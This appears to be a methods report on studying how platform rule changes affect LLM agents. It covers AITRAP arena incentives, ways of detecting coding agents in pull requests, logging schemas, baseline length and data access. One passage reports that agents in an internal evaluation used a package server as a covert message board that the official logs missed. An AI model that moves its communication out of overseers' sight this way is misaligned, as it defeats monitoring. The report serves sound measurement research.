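AITRAP is an online arena with 22 agent seats, each running a language model. Agents earn credits by adding reasoning steps to shared problems, through actions called deepen, branch, converge and reconstruct. The platform changed its rules on 19 and 21 October 2026. In an unreviewed preprint, *Incentive Pathologies in a Live LLM Agent Arena*, Lei and Lei (2026) report that the four highest-scoring seats held 97.2 per cent of the total score on 19 October and 49.4 per cent on 25 October. They describe this as an association and decline to assign a cause.

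The timing alone justifies their caution. The first change altered the tax on agents' daily earnings, and the second, exactly two days later, altered the rewards for different actions. No figures are reported between 19 October and 22 October, when the top four's share was already between 49 and 50 per cent. Nearly all of the fall therefore happened in three days that included both changes. A measurement on 20 or 21 October might have shown whether the fall began before the second change.

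The second change, on 21 October, also included new code for choosing agents' actions, which replaced a built-in preference for the deepen action in some agents. The same update raised the reward for converge from 10 credits to 40 and for reconstruct from 10 to 50. If the agents that had this preference then deepened less often, they might have been responding to the rewards or just running the new code, so a study of how agents respond to incentives has to hold the code fixed.

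The tax change would be a surprising cause of the fall, because it would have tended to increase the top seats' share if agents had carried on as before. It cut the top rate from 98 to 75 per cent, so the highest earners kept 25 per cent of each extra credit instead of 2 per cent, while the lowest earners went from paying no tax to paying 25 per cent. But agents may have changed what they did, and the study cannot separate their response from the direct effect of the new rates.

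The outcome has a related weakness. Lei and Lei calculate each score after taxes, refunds and bonuses, so a rule change can alter the scores even if every agent behaves as before. The fall is also suspiciously fast for a measure they describe as cumulative. If the top four seats had kept their points and earned nothing more, the other 18 would have needed about 35 times their previous total within three days to reach half of the total score. This may have happened, or the platform may have recalculated old scores, which would be a change in how scores are recorded.

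#### An announced bonus that differed from the code

On 21 October, AITRAP announced a tenfold reward for continuing a line of reasoning at a depth of four or more. Lei and Lei reconstructed the rule from the platform's code and found that it typically paid 2.85 times the basic reward, and only under four conditions. For example, an agent earned no bonus if it had created the previous step itself or if another agent had already continued that step. Some steps that met all four conditions still earned no bonus, so there may be a fifth condition that nobody has identified.

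The bonus had also been active since at least 20 October, about 40 hours before the announcement. Agents that learned from their payments could have responded before the announcement, while those that relied on it would have expected more than the platform paid. The start of the bonus and its announcement are therefore two treatments with different dates, and both fall between the only measurements of the top-four share.

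#### The researcher's role and the missing data

The first author created AITRAP and deployed both rule changes, so the study is not a natural experiment. Lei and Lei disclose his role and state that he operates none of the 22 seats but created test steps through one of them, agentglm, which had the second-highest score in the 25 October data. They exclude the test steps from their main calculations, but an independent researcher would still need to check the results.

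That check would be difficult because Lei and Lei did not keep the 19 October leaderboard. They could not calculate the share of the top ten seats that day, and the 97.2 per cent baseline, the only reported value from before the changes, may be impossible to verify. Four of the study's ten snapshots are also not archived, but the top-four comparison did not use them.

The missing snapshots matter more for another result, a fall in recorded events per reasoning step from 7.36 to 7.07 over nine days. The downward trend is statistically significant even without the four snapshots, but that doesn't show that a rule change caused it. The ratio was already falling by about 0.04 a day before either change, and the fall did not speed up afterwards. From 22 to 25 October it was about 0.03 a day.

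Because AITRAP's creator controls its rules, he could run a much stronger study. Lei and Lei propose an experiment that varies the rewards and the action-selection code independently while keeping the tax fixed. Assigning different rewards to randomly chosen seats would help, but all 22 seats work on the same problems, so one seat's reward could change what another earns. Switching the whole arena between the two versions of the rules in randomly ordered periods would avoid having both in force at once, but each period would need to be long enough for the effects of the previous one to fade.

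## Recognising agents, operators and models in the data

Before estimating a rule's effect, a researcher has to work out which accounts are agents, which agents share an operator, and which run on the same model.

Without separating agents from people, the researcher measures a mixture, in which a rule's effect on agents looks smaller than it is.

A researcher who does not link agents to operators can mistake one person's decision for a general response. In one project that *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) examined, a single maintainer made 1,107 of the 1,145 commits that disclosed AI use. If that maintainer had stopped disclosing, the project's count would have fallen by 97 per cent. Similarly, when an operator opens a new account after a ban, it looks as if one agent has left and another has arrived.

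A researcher who doesn't know which models the agents run on can mistake a model update for a response to the rule change, or treat thousands of agents that react alike because they run on the same model as independent evidence.

### Signals for coding agents

Coding agents leave four main kinds of trace in pull requests. The examples come from *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) and from AIDev, the public dataset of agentic pull requests.

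| Signal | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bot account | devin-ai-integration[bot] | Misses agents that use their operator's account |
| Prefix on the branch name | codex/ or copilot/ | The operator can rename the branch |
| Label on the pull request | codex | Few agents have one |
| Commit trailer | Co-Authored-By: Claude | The operator can switch it off |

*Agentic Much?* (2026) lists rules for detecting 63 coding agents. Of these rules, 79 check authors and co-authors, 20 check branches (separate lines of work in which contributors prepare changes), and only 4 check labels, the tags that GitHub displays on a pull request. Another 93 look for files such as CLAUDE.md, which can show that a project has set up an agent but not which changes the agent wrote.

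Milanese and colleagues first checked each pull request's branch, tags and author for a match with an agent. If they found none, they checked its commit authors and co-authors. They ignored assignees at this stage because a developer can assign Copilot to a pull request just to review it.

Studies usually count any activity they can't attribute to a bot or agent as human. For example, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) classed a pull request as human if its author was not a bot and it contained no evidence of an agent. The "human" category in such data may therefore include work by undetected agents.

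### AIDev and its time coverage

*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes the AIDev dataset, which contains 932,791 pull requests by five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) in 116,211 repositories. The data end on 1 August 2025, before the 2026 rule changes.

Later versions of AIDev may cover more recent pull requests, but accounts of them conflict. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, used version 5 and date its collection to 31 March 2026. If so, it covers about six weeks after GitHub let projects close pull requests to outsiders, but not the June cap on open pull requests. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, report that pull-request coverage in the May 2026 release still ends in July 2025. Anyone using AIDev should count the pull requests per month in the downloaded copy before choosing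 a rule change.

About 87 per cent of the pull requests in the original version of AIDev come from Codex, so an average over all of them mostly describes one agent. AIDev also relies on a single signal to identify each agent, which makes it sensitive to any rule or setting that affects that signal.

### Error rates

Both the precision and the recall of a detection method matter. Precision is the share of flagged items that come from agents, and recall is the share of agents' items that the method flags. Khosravani and Mockus measured precision by hand-labelling 495 items from World of Code, an archive of more than 180 million repositories.

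| Signal | Precision, October 2025 data | Precision, April 2026 data |
|---|---|---|
| Bot account | 100% | 100% |
| Text in the commit message | 75.0% | 90.5% |
| Suffix on the author's name | 78.9% | 86.8% |
| Configuration file | Not measured | 92.0% |

The figure for configuration files measures whether the file was genuine, not whether anyone used the agent. Some of the errors in author names came from people named Claude. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) did better by searching for known agents among authors and co-authors, and a manual check of 500 commits found no errors.

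Recall is much worse, and nobody can know its true value without a complete list of agents' work. Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 Claude Code commits by combining bot accounts with message text. They found only 28,154 of these, or 3.3 per cent, using bot accounts alone.

An agent's apparent activity also depends on whether a study counts pull requests or commits. Codex had 814,522 pull requests in AIDev but only 843 detectable commits in World of Code, whereas Claude Code had 5,137 pull requests and 850,157 commits. Khosravani and Mockus attribute the difference partly to squash merging, which combines a pull request's commits into one and can erase the agent's name. If a rule change led insiders to have their agents commit directly instead of opening pull requests, AIDev would wrongly show a fall in agent activity.

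Some pull requests made with agents also remain in the "human" group. *AgenTag* (2026) found that at least 5 per cent of AIDev's human-labelled pull requests disclosed an agent's help. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) checked pull requests that AIDev had not flagged and found visible signs of AI authorship in 5.5 per cent of them (95 per cent confidence interval 2.8 to 8.9). Both figures are minimums, since even a manual check misses agents that leave no trace.

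#### Detection without signatures

Software can also be trained to detect agents by the style of their work. Horikawa and colleagues removed the signatures from commits and trained detectors on what was left. The best detector on the full data ranked a random agent commit above a random human one 85.9 per cent of the time. But agents made only 5.9 per cent of the commits, and at the chosen threshold 33.2 per cent of the flagged commits came from agents. The detector also missed half of the agents' commits. A recent language model, gpt-6-sol, did no better, with an estimated precision of 14.3 per cent when given 16 examples.

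*AgenTag* reports a more encouraging F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.85 for pull-request text, but its sample had equal numbers of agents and humans. If precision and recall were both 85 per cent in that sample, the same detector would have a precision of only about 26 per cent where agents made 5.9 per cent of submissions, because it would wrongly flag more human submissions than it correctly flagged agent ones.

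### Linking agents to operators and models

A bot account identifies the tool but not the operator, because many operators may use the same account. The researcher has to look for the person who started the task, for example in the pull request's event history or among the co-authors. The coding agent Aider makes this easier by adding a suffix to the developer's own name.

One developer can also appear under several names and email addresses. World of Code links these identities when they share a distinctive name or the same text before the @ in an email address. Khosravani and Mockus exclude bot accounts from this process so that an agent's work does not merge into a person's history. The process still misses an operator who deliberately uses unrelated names. A study of a ban should therefore look for new accounts that submit similar work to the same projects soon after the ban, and report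 results with and without linking them to the banned accounts.

Models are harder to identify than tools. Some Claude trailers name the model and its version, but others give only the name Claude, and tools such as Cursor can run models from several developers. If the model's name is missing, the researcher can ask operators or the platform for it, or at least record which tool each agent uses and when that tool's default model changed.

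### When a rule changes the label

The main danger is that a rule can change whether agents are recognisable without changing much of what they do. For example, if a project says it no longer wants submissions from agents, some operators might stop, but many might just remove the trailer. Below, a "labelled" submission is one that carries any of the signals the study uses to detect agents, not just GitHub's tags.

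| Submissions per month (invented) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, labelled | 80 | 40 | −50% |
| Agents, unlabelled | 20 | 50 | +150% |
| All agents | 100 | 90 | −10% |
| People | 200 | 200 | 0% |
| Everything without a label | 220 | 250 | +14% |
| All submissions | 300 | 290 | −3% |

Labelled submissions fell by about half, while agents' actual submissions fell by only a tenth. The share of agent submissions that carried a label also fell, from 80 to 44 per cent, which is 0.55 of its old level, and 0.9 × 0.55 is about 0.5.

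Using unlabelled submissions as a human comparison group makes the error worse. They appear to rise by 30 because they now include more hidden agents, so difference-in-differences gives −40 − 30 = −70, whereas the true effect is −10.

A disclosure rule, like Amazon's requirement that sellers' agents identify themselves, causes the opposite error because it adds labels to agents that were already active. Some open-source projects also have rules about labelling. Of the projects whose agent instruction files contain rules for commit messages, 7.4 per cent prohibit crediting an AI and 3.5 per cent require it, according to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026).

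Software settings unrelated to the rule can also change labels. Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code, can add a trailer to a commit naming Copilot as co-author. This setting was originally off by default. On 16 April 2026, It's FOSS reports, Microsoft merged a change that turned it on for any commit involving AI, even if the AI had only completed a line. There was no release note. According to Horikawa and colleagues, the default changed in three consecutive releases. Researchers counting these trailers that spring could have mistaken the effect of the setting for a surge in agents' work.

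### Remedies for label change

Researchers need to identify agents by signals that the rule change doesn't affect. If a project bans commit trailers that name an AI tool, branch names may still identify agents. But if it bans agents altogether, operators have a reason to remove every signal. A safer method is to select operators who submitted labelled work before the announcement and count everything they submit afterwards, labelled or not. This count includes some work they did by hand and omits new operators, but it won't fall just because operators stop labelling their work.

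A style detector is a riskier substitute because its accuracy can change too. Horikawa and colleagues trained one on commits from June 2025 and left it unchanged. Its ranking score for Copilot fell from 0.83 in July 2025 to 0.61 in May 2026, then recovered to 0.78 in August. Fewer commits contained Copilot's standard template text during the low period. The detector also relied heavily on message length, since the typical Claude Code message had 73 words and the typical human one had 10. If a rule led agents to write shorter messages, the detector could therefore miss them.

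Researchers can draw random samples of unlabelled submissions from before and after the rule and have people check them for signs of an agent, without knowing which period each one comes from. In the invented case, a perfect check would find agents in 9 per cent of unlabelled submissions before the rule and 20 per cent after it. Adding these to the labelled submissions gives agent totals of 80 + 0.09 × 220, or about 100, before and 40 + 0.20 × 250 = 90 after. In a larger dataset with the same proportions, checking 200 unlabelled submissions from each period would have about an 87 per cent chance of detecting the rise in the agents' share.

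Checks are imperfect, and operators who want to evade a ban may hide their agents more carefully once it takes effect. The sample would then underestimate the share of hidden agents most in the period after the ban, when the estimate matters most. Confidential interviews with some operators could help show how many agents the check misses.

**Calculate bounds on the hidden share.** *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* tests its conclusions by treating part of the supposedly human code as hidden agent code. A rule-change study can do something similar with counts:

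agent submissions = labelled submissions ÷ (1 − hidden share)

Suppose the researcher knows only that the hidden share was between 10 and 30 per cent before the rule and between 10 and 60 per cent after it. That puts the number of agent submissions between 89 and 114 before the rule and between 44 and 100 after it. The true change could range from a 61 per cent fall to a 13 per cent rise, so the labelled counts alone cannot show whether the rule reduced agents' activity.

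**Researchers can use totals that do not depend on labels.** In the invented case, total submissions fell by 10, which is the correct effect because people's submissions stayed the same. Totals work best where agents make a large share of submissions. Where agents make only 5.9 per cent, as in the commits Horikawa and colleagues studied, a 10 per cent fall in agents' work lowers the total by 0.6 per cent, which ordinary variation would probably hide.

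### Estimating effects from population shares

A researcher may know roughly what share of a group is human without knowing which members are human. In their March 2026 paper, Overman and colleagues use such shares to estimate a treatment's effect on humans.

Comparing groups with different mixes of humans and agents can help separate a treatment's effects on each. Suppose a treatment raises average activity by 0.3 in a group that is 80 per cent human and lowers it by 0.3 in a group that is 20 per cent human (invented figures). If each group's effect is a weighted average of one effect on humans and one on agents, a straight line through the two results gives +0.5 for an all-human group and −0.5 for an all-agent group.

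The full method also allows for effects that spread between accounts:

1. Give each account a probability of being human, for example from a classifier.
2. Form groups that differ in their average probability and in how much treatment they receive.
3. Fit an equation that predicts each group's average outcome from its human share, its treatment and the whole population's treatment and previous outcome.
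4. Use the equation to project what humans would do if everyone received the treatment and if nobody did, and subtract.

The method requires a large population, random assignment of treatment, and probabilities that give the right average for each group. Accounts must not switch between human and agent, and the treatment must not affect which they are. The groups must cover all four combinations of high or low human share and high or low treatment, and the overall treatment level must vary over time. The fitted equation uses the same spillover term for every group, so the estimate could be wrong if agents and humans react differently to other accounts' activity.

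Overman and colleagues tested the method on a simulated dating forum with 100 human and 100 AI users, all played by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Prompts made the "humans" optimistic and the "AI users" cynical. The treatment replaced one of the four discussions in a user's feed with a couple's success story, and the outcome was how many of the four items the user liked or replied to. The researchers found the true effects by running the same forum with everyone treated and with nobody treated. The effects were +0.505 for humans and −0.418 for AI users, for an average of +0.043.

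Across ten runs, methods that ignored the two types of user gave estimates near zero. With a classifier that misclassified about 2 per cent of users, the new method's average error for humans was 0.037 over the 12 rounds after the warm-up. However, the test conditions favoured the method, because half the users were human, the average probability was correct by design, and even the weakest classifier misclassified only about 8 per cent of users. The detectors for coding agents are far less accurate.

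Mathematically, the method can also estimate effects on agents if the researcher sets the human share to zero instead of one in the final step, because the equation already contains a separate baseline and direct effect for agents. But the published tests cover the estimates for humans, and agents are often a small minority. If the available groups are 90 and 100 per cent human, the researcher has to extrapolate from 90 per cent to zero, and an error of 0.01 in the result for the 90 per cent group becomes an error of 0.1 in the estimate for agents.

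Platforms rarely assign rules at random, and a rule against agents may lead operators to do the work by hand, which changes their accounts from agent-run to human-run. The method would suit a platform that assigned a rule by lottery, if the rule didn't cause such switching.

Without a lottery, a researcher could borrow only the idea of comparing groups with different mixes. The researcher would group accounts by their pre-announcement probability of being an agent, apply difference-in-differences to each group, and extend the line through the estimates to a group made up entirely of agents. Overman and colleagues did not test this design, which needs parallel trends in every group and is very sensitive to errors in the probabilities. If a group estimated to be 30 per cent agents is really 15 per cent, and only agents respond to the rule, dividing the group's change by 0.3 gives half the true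 effect.

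## What to log and how long a baseline to keep

Some data can't be recovered after a rule change. If no one recorded which model an agent ran on in May, or how often a platform blocked it in June, researchers will have to guess later. A researcher who works with a platform or with operators can ask them to keep a fuller record, but should ask before any particular rule change is expected, because the baseline has to end before the change is announced.

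The proposed schema below groups the fields to record into four layers. Beside each field is a rival explanation it helps rule out, meaning something other than the effect under study that could produce the same result.

| Layer | Field | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Full text of every version | The new wording did not change what agents could do |
| Rule | Version of the code that applies the rule | The platform applied a different rule from the one it announced |
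| Rule | Dates of announcement, legal effect and technical enforcement | Operators reacted before the "after" period began |
| Rule | Each block, warning or ban, with its time and target | Bans on a few accounts caused the whole fall |
| Agent | A pseudonym that stays the same over time | New agents replaced old ones, and no agent changed |
| Agent | The operator's pseudonym | One operator's decision affected many agents |
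| Agent | Model requested and model that responded | A model update caused the change |
| Agent | Version of the instructions | Operators gave their agents different tasks |
| Agent | Harness version and list of tools | Agents gained or lost a tool |
| Action | Each task and every attempt at it | Agents stopped trying, or kept trying and failed |
| Action | Outcome: completed, refused by the platform, declined by the model, or failed | Technical errors look like compliance |
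| Action | Times of the attempt and its completion | A weekly cycle or a backlog caused the change |
| Action | Target, such as a project or listing | The activity moved elsewhere |
| Link | Sender and recipient of each message, and the message it answers | Agents copied one another instead of responding to the rule |
| Link | Shared resources used, and their state at the time | A longer queue or a new price slowed the agents |

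The instructions field also lets the researcher tell whether an operator rewrote the instructions because of the rule or the agent adjusted by itself. An operator who won't share the instructions can supply a hash, a short code computed from the text that changes whenever the text does. The hash shows when the operator edited the instructions but not what changed.

Timestamps should be accurate to the second. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* found that 57.7 per cent of merged agentic pull requests were merged within six minutes of opening, so a daily snapshot of open pull requests would miss most of them.

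### Refused attempts

Public records usually include only the actions that succeeded. When GitHub's cap stops an agent from opening a pull request, researchers have no pull request to count. This invented log follows one agent with one task in a capped project.

| Time (invented) | Attempt | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Open a pull request | Refused: cap reached |
| 09:14:40 | Open a pull request | Refused: cap reached |
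| 09:16:05 | Open a draft | Completed |

An outsider would see one draft and no sign that the agent had met the cap.

Logging refusals also helps the researcher tell whether agents have adapted. Suppose agents completed 100 submissions a day before a rule and complete 40 a day after it. If they still attempt 100 and the platform refuses 60, they have not adapted, and activity would probably return as soon as the rule ended. If they attempt only 40, the agents or their operators have learned the limit. The researcher should count tasks as well as attempts, because 20 tasks refused three times each also produce 60 refusals.

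Confusing a platform's refusal with a model's decision not to act can ruin a result. In *Toward Agentic Governance*, Zhang, Chu and Krishnan (2026) tested how language models respond when someone challenges a forum post. In one experiment they ran too many agents at once, and the model provider's rate limit rejected many of the calls. Their software recorded each rejected call as a decision not to reply. The error rate reached 82 per cent in the data for two Moltbook communities, and fell below 2 per cent when they repeated the calls one or two at a time. A platform rule that limits how often agents can act would produce similar errors, and a study with the same fault would record the blocked actions as decisions not to act.

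### Model versions

The forum study also shows why logging only the model's name is not enough. Zhang and colleagues took archived posts and challenges from Reddit and Moltbook, asked models how they would respond, and measured how often each chose not to reply. On r/buildapc, a Reddit community about building computers, they attribute a rise of 25 percentage points in this rate to an unannounced change of Claude version, and a difference of 51 points to a change of provider. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the change the paper names.

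The 25-point figure comes from Claude Code, where the alias "opus" selects whichever version of the Opus model is current. An operator who uses the alias can therefore get a new model without changing any setting. With the alias, which then pointed to Opus 4.6, the agent did not reply in 32 per cent of 40 cases, compared with 7 per cent of 1,000 cases with Opus 4.7 selected explicitly. Zhang and colleagues attribute only about 2.5 of the 25 points to the model version, about 12.5 to the harness and 10 to the harness's default system prompt, the standing instructions it gives the model.

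This breakdown is also uncertain because it rests on about 40 cases per condition. It is also hard to reconcile with the finding that Opus 4.7 failed to reply about equally often with the harness (7 per cent) and without it (8 per cent). Perhaps the harness affected only the older model, or the two runs differed in some setting that nobody logged. On Moltbook, the gap between the two versions was close to zero.

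The 51-point figure is the range across all the models when they had no policy to follow, from 51.5 per cent for Opus 4.7 to almost zero for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B. These models come from different providers, but they also differ greatly in size, and only Opus ran inside a harness.

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 make a cleaner comparison, because they share a provider and the researchers called both directly through the API. GPT-5.4 did not reply in 12.6 per cent of cases and GPT-5.5 did not reply in 40.5 per cent, a difference of 27.9 points. If half the agents on a forum moved from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 in the week of a rule change, and behaved as in this test, the share of unanswered challenges would rise by about 14 points even if the rule had no effect. The gap was 50.3 points on r/Showerthoughts and 3.3 on r/buildapc, so a researcher can't measure the effect of a model update in one community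 and subtract it from the results in another.

These were replies to test prompts, so the exact rates may not carry over to deployed agents. The sensitivity probably will, and it extends to small parts of the prompt. When the researchers changed only the community named in the prompt, Opus 4.7's rate ranged from 42.7 to 97.7 per cent. They recommend recording the model version that responded, how the agent reached it, the system prompt, and the parser (the software that turns the model's text into a recorded decision).

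A provider might also alter a model without changing its name. To detect this, a researcher could send the same test prompts through the same harness every week. With about 290 independent prompts before the change and 290 after it, the researcher would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 20 to 30 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

### Links between agents

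A log has to record which software performed each action as well as which account, because account names can hide contact between agents. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code act through their users' accounts, so when one of them responds to another agent's pull request, GitHub records the response as a person's. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* found only two direct actions by one agent on another's work among 33,596 agentic pull requests, and it treats that number as a minimum.

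Agents can also communicate through resources not meant for messages. In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI evaluation used a server that supplied software packages as a message board. METR, a research organisation, counted about 1,200 agents that posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. A log of official messages would have contained none of them. The link layer should therefore include any file, server or queue that several agents can change, with the time of each read and write.

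### Choosing the length of the baseline

A baseline should consist of whole weeks. Suppose agents submit 100 pull requests each weekday and 40 each weekend day (invented numbers), an average of about 83 a day. A ten-day baseline averages 88 if it starts on a Monday and 76 if it starts on a Friday.

Growth causes a larger error. If activity grows by 3 per cent a week and the researcher compares the first week under a new rule with the average of a 12-week baseline, a rule with no effect would seem to raise activity by 21 per cent. The researcher can correct for this with a comparison group or by projecting the trend forward, but a short baseline gives a poor estimate of the trend. The next table shows the standard error of a straight-line forecast for the fourth week after the baseline ends. It assumes that activity varies around the line independently from week to week, with a standard deviation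 of 5 per cent.

| Weeks in the baseline | Standard error of the forecast |
|---|---|
| 4 | 13% |
| 8 | 6% |
| 12 | 4% |
| 26 | 2% |

A baseline can be too long, even though longer is always better by this measure. Growth seldom follows a single straight line for six months. If operators replace their models every six weeks, a 26-week baseline also includes about four replacements, so its oldest data come from models that are no longer in use.

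A reasonable compromise is to keep at least 26 weeks of records but estimate the trend from the last 8 to 12 whole weeks before the announcement. These lengths are a rule of thumb, and a noisy outcome may need more. The researcher can also run the analysis on older dates when no rule changed, as in the test suggested for the Perplexity injunction. If it finds false "effects" of 10 per cent near model releases, a 10 per cent fall after the real rule change is weak evidence when a model was released in the same fortnight.

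When a model release falls within those last 8 to 12 weeks, shortening the baseline to exclude it makes the forecast less accurate. Going from eight weeks to four doubles the error. The researcher can instead estimate a separate level for each model, or follow only the agents that kept the same model throughout. Operators who don't upgrade may be unusual, so a result for their agents may not apply to the rest.

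Every action also needs the same amount of time to reach its outcome. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* used agent data that ended on 30 July 2025 and human data collected in June 2026. Of the closed human pull requests, 8.1 per cent had closed after the agent data ended. Correcting for this raised the ratio of agent to human variance between repositories from 1.39 to 1.76. In a rule-change study, the researcher could record the status of every submission, whether from before or after the change, exactly 14 days after it opened.

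### A model-release calendar and frozen snapshots

A calendar of model releases shows which changes could affect the agents during the study. Operators switch models at different times, so the release date alone doesn't establish when a particular agent changed.

| Date (invented) | Event | Agents that may change |
|---|---|---|
| 4 May | A developer releases model B and points its alias to it | Those that use the alias |
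| 11 May | A coding tool makes model B its default | Those on the tool's default settings |
| 25 May | The platform announces a rule | All |
| 8 June | A harness update changes the system prompt | Those on that harness |
| 15 June | The platform starts to enforce the rule | All that the rule covers |
| 29 June | The developer retires model A | Those that had stayed on model A |

The researcher can compare the calendar with the logged model names to see when each agent actually switched. In this example, a study of agents that stayed on model A could follow them for only two weeks after enforcement began. If exposed agents mostly use the alias and unexposed ones don't, the release on 4 May would also disturb the trends that difference-in-differences compares.

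The researcher should also keep frozen snapshots (dated, unedited copies) of the rules, the instruction files and the activity data. A loss like that of AITRAP's early leaderboard can make a baseline impossible to check. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* reports that 33 of its 404 repositories were no longer accessible when revisited in 2026. About 11 per cent of the agentic pull requests in its comparison lacked a known creation time or had a target branch that had since been deleted. Of these, 84 per cent had merged, compared with 60 per cent of the others, so excluding the incomplete records would have removed a disproportionate share of merged pull requests. A weekly snapshot, with extra copies on the day of the announcement and the day before enforcement, would prevent most such losses.

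### How many independent agents there are

Statisticians call the variance factor from the first section the design effect. If agents fall into clusters of size *m*, such as agents running on the same model, it is 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *r* is the correlation within a cluster. Dividing the number of agents by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent agents.

Suppose a study has 10,000 agents, with 2,000 on each of five models, and the correlation *r* between agents on the same model is 0.2 (invented numbers). The design effect is 1 + 1,999 × 0.2, or about 401, so the effective sample size is 10,000 ÷ 401, or about 25. If the agents' weekly submissions have a standard deviation of 10, the standard error of the average is about 2, instead of the 0.1 it would be if all the agents were independent.

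Adding agents on the same five models would hardly increase the effective number of agents. For large clusters, that number approaches the number of clusters divided by *r*, which here is 5 ÷ 0.2 = 25. Spreading the same 10,000 agents over ten models would raise it to about 50. With only five models, the researcher also has little evidence for estimating *r*, so the standard error is itself uncertain.

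*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* gives real values of *r* for how long pull requests take to resolve, with repositories as the clusters. The design effects and effective numbers below are calculated from its figures, using the average number of pull requests per repository.

| Sample | Pull requests | Repositories | *r* | Design effect | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, main sample | 25,841 | 392 | 0.39 | 26 | 980 |
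| Agents, matched with humans | 10,623 | 280 | 0.30 | 12 | 880 |
| Humans, same repositories | 36,102 | 280 | 0.17 | 23 | 1,590 |

Doubling the number of repositories would raise the effective sample size from about 980 to about 1,960, while collecting twice as many pull requests from the same 392 repositories would raise it only to about 990. The true numbers are probably lower for a simple average over all pull requests, because a few repositories contribute far more than others. The correlation also depends on which repositories are sampled, since removing one lowered it from 0.39 to 0.31.

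These correlations are for how long pull requests take. A study that compares each repository with its own past removes the stable differences between repositories, so *r* should instead be the correlation between changes in that time. A researcher can estimate it by splitting the baseline into two periods and checking how similarly pull requests in the same repository changed from one to the other. It may be well below 0.39, but it could rise after the rule takes effect if repositories respond differently.

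### Existing tracing standards

Operators may already collect some of the fields in this schema. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, standardises the records software produces about its own operation. Its *Gen AI* lists attributes for generative AI, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* specifies which of them an agent's records should include.

| Field in the schema | OpenTelemetry attribute | Limitation |
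|---|---|---|
| Agent's identity | `gen_ai.agent.id` | Identifies the agent but not its operator |
| Model requested | `gen_ai.request.model` | May be only an alias |
| Model that responded | `gen_ai.response.model` | Recommended, not required |
| Instructions | `gen_ai.system_instructions` | Recorded only if the operator opts in |
| Tools | `gen_ai.tool.definitions` | Full details are off by default |
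| Attempted act and target | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | May contain sensitive data |
| Refused act | `error.type` | Gives a type of error, not the rule behind it |
| Messages | `gen_ai.conversation.id` | Links messages within one conversation |
| Operator, platform rule, state of a shared queue | None | The researcher has to add them |

VS Code Copilot, Codex and Claude Code can all export OpenTelemetry data, according to OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*. By default, the data leave out prompts and tool arguments. A researcher could then see that an agent used its tool for opening pull requests but not which project it chose, and so could not detect displacement. The log may also record a platform's refusal as a successful call if the tool passes the refusal message to the model as an ordinary result.

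The researcher can add custom fields for the operator and the rule, but everyone who supplies data has to fill them in the same way. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) notes that OpenTelemetry can carry any metadata but does not define how to record authority delegated to an agent. TinyFish's *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader* adds that the conventions do not yet cover authorisation, approval or policy enforcement. According to *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), some audit-trail systems record identity, authorisation and chains of delegation. These systems could supply the operator field.

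For the link layer, PROV-DM is a better starting point. This World Wide Web Consortium vocabulary describes which activities and agents produced something and what it derives from. A researcher could use it to record that one agent's price change derived from another's. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) counts PROV-DM and OpenTelemetry among the useful building blocks but concludes that no unified format for agent traces exists yet. *AgentTrace* (2026) proposes a format that also includes the agent's deliberations, which could help a researcher find when an agent first took a rule into account.

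OpenTelemetry's conventions are also still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that they moved to their own repository in June 2026 and had no official release there by 21 August. The attribute `gen_ai.provider.name` has already replaced `gen_ai.system`. If operators updated their software in the week of a rule change, a count based on the old name would fall even if the agents made as many calls as before. The researcher should log which version of the conventions each operator uses and ask operators not to change it during the study.

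## Getting access to the data

No party holds every field in the logging schema. A platform has records of the attempts it refused, an operator has the agent's instructions, and a model provider can tell which version of a model responded. Each of the six main routes to these records has gaps, so a researcher will often need to combine two of them.

| Route | What it reveals | What it hides | How it can fail |
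|---|---|---|---|
| Public APIs and archives | Completed public actions and their times | Refused attempts, private activity and usually the model | The collector misses busy periods, or the platform changes the feed |
| Public blockchains | Time, amount and addresses of each payment | Who controls an address and what they bought | Operators change addresses or pay another way |
| Agreement with a platform | Refusals, enforcement dates and links between accounts | Activity on other platforms | The platform chooses the data or delays publication |
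| Model provider's logs | Model version, instructions and tool calls on any platform | Agents that run on other companies' models | An operator who changes provider seems to have stopped |
| Logs donated by operators | Tasks, instructions and attempts on any platform | Operators who do not volunteer | Operators who break the rule drop out |
| Legal rights of access | Internal data the platform would not volunteer | Platforms outside the law's scope | Regulators or platforms refuse or take too long |

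### The Moltbook Observatory Archive

A program can collect data incrementally by regularly copying new public records into a growing dataset. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) describes a collector that requests the 50 newest Moltbook posts every two minutes, refreshes agents' profiles every 15 minutes, and saves community details and site-wide totals every hour. The release it describes, which anyone can download, covers 27 January to 14 April 2026 and contains about 2.6 million posts and 1.2 million comments.

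At 50 posts every two minutes, the collector can save at most 36,000 posts a day. That was enough in March and April, when the median day had 20,421 posts. But Gautam and colleagues estimate that they caught fewer than 10 per cent of the 371,085 posts they report for 9 February. Moltbook had introduced its caps on new agents the day before, so a study of those caps would compare periods with very different coverage. In the crawl by Zerhoudi and colleagues, the surge comes two or three days later and its peak is less than half the size, so anyone studying that week should compare the two datasets.

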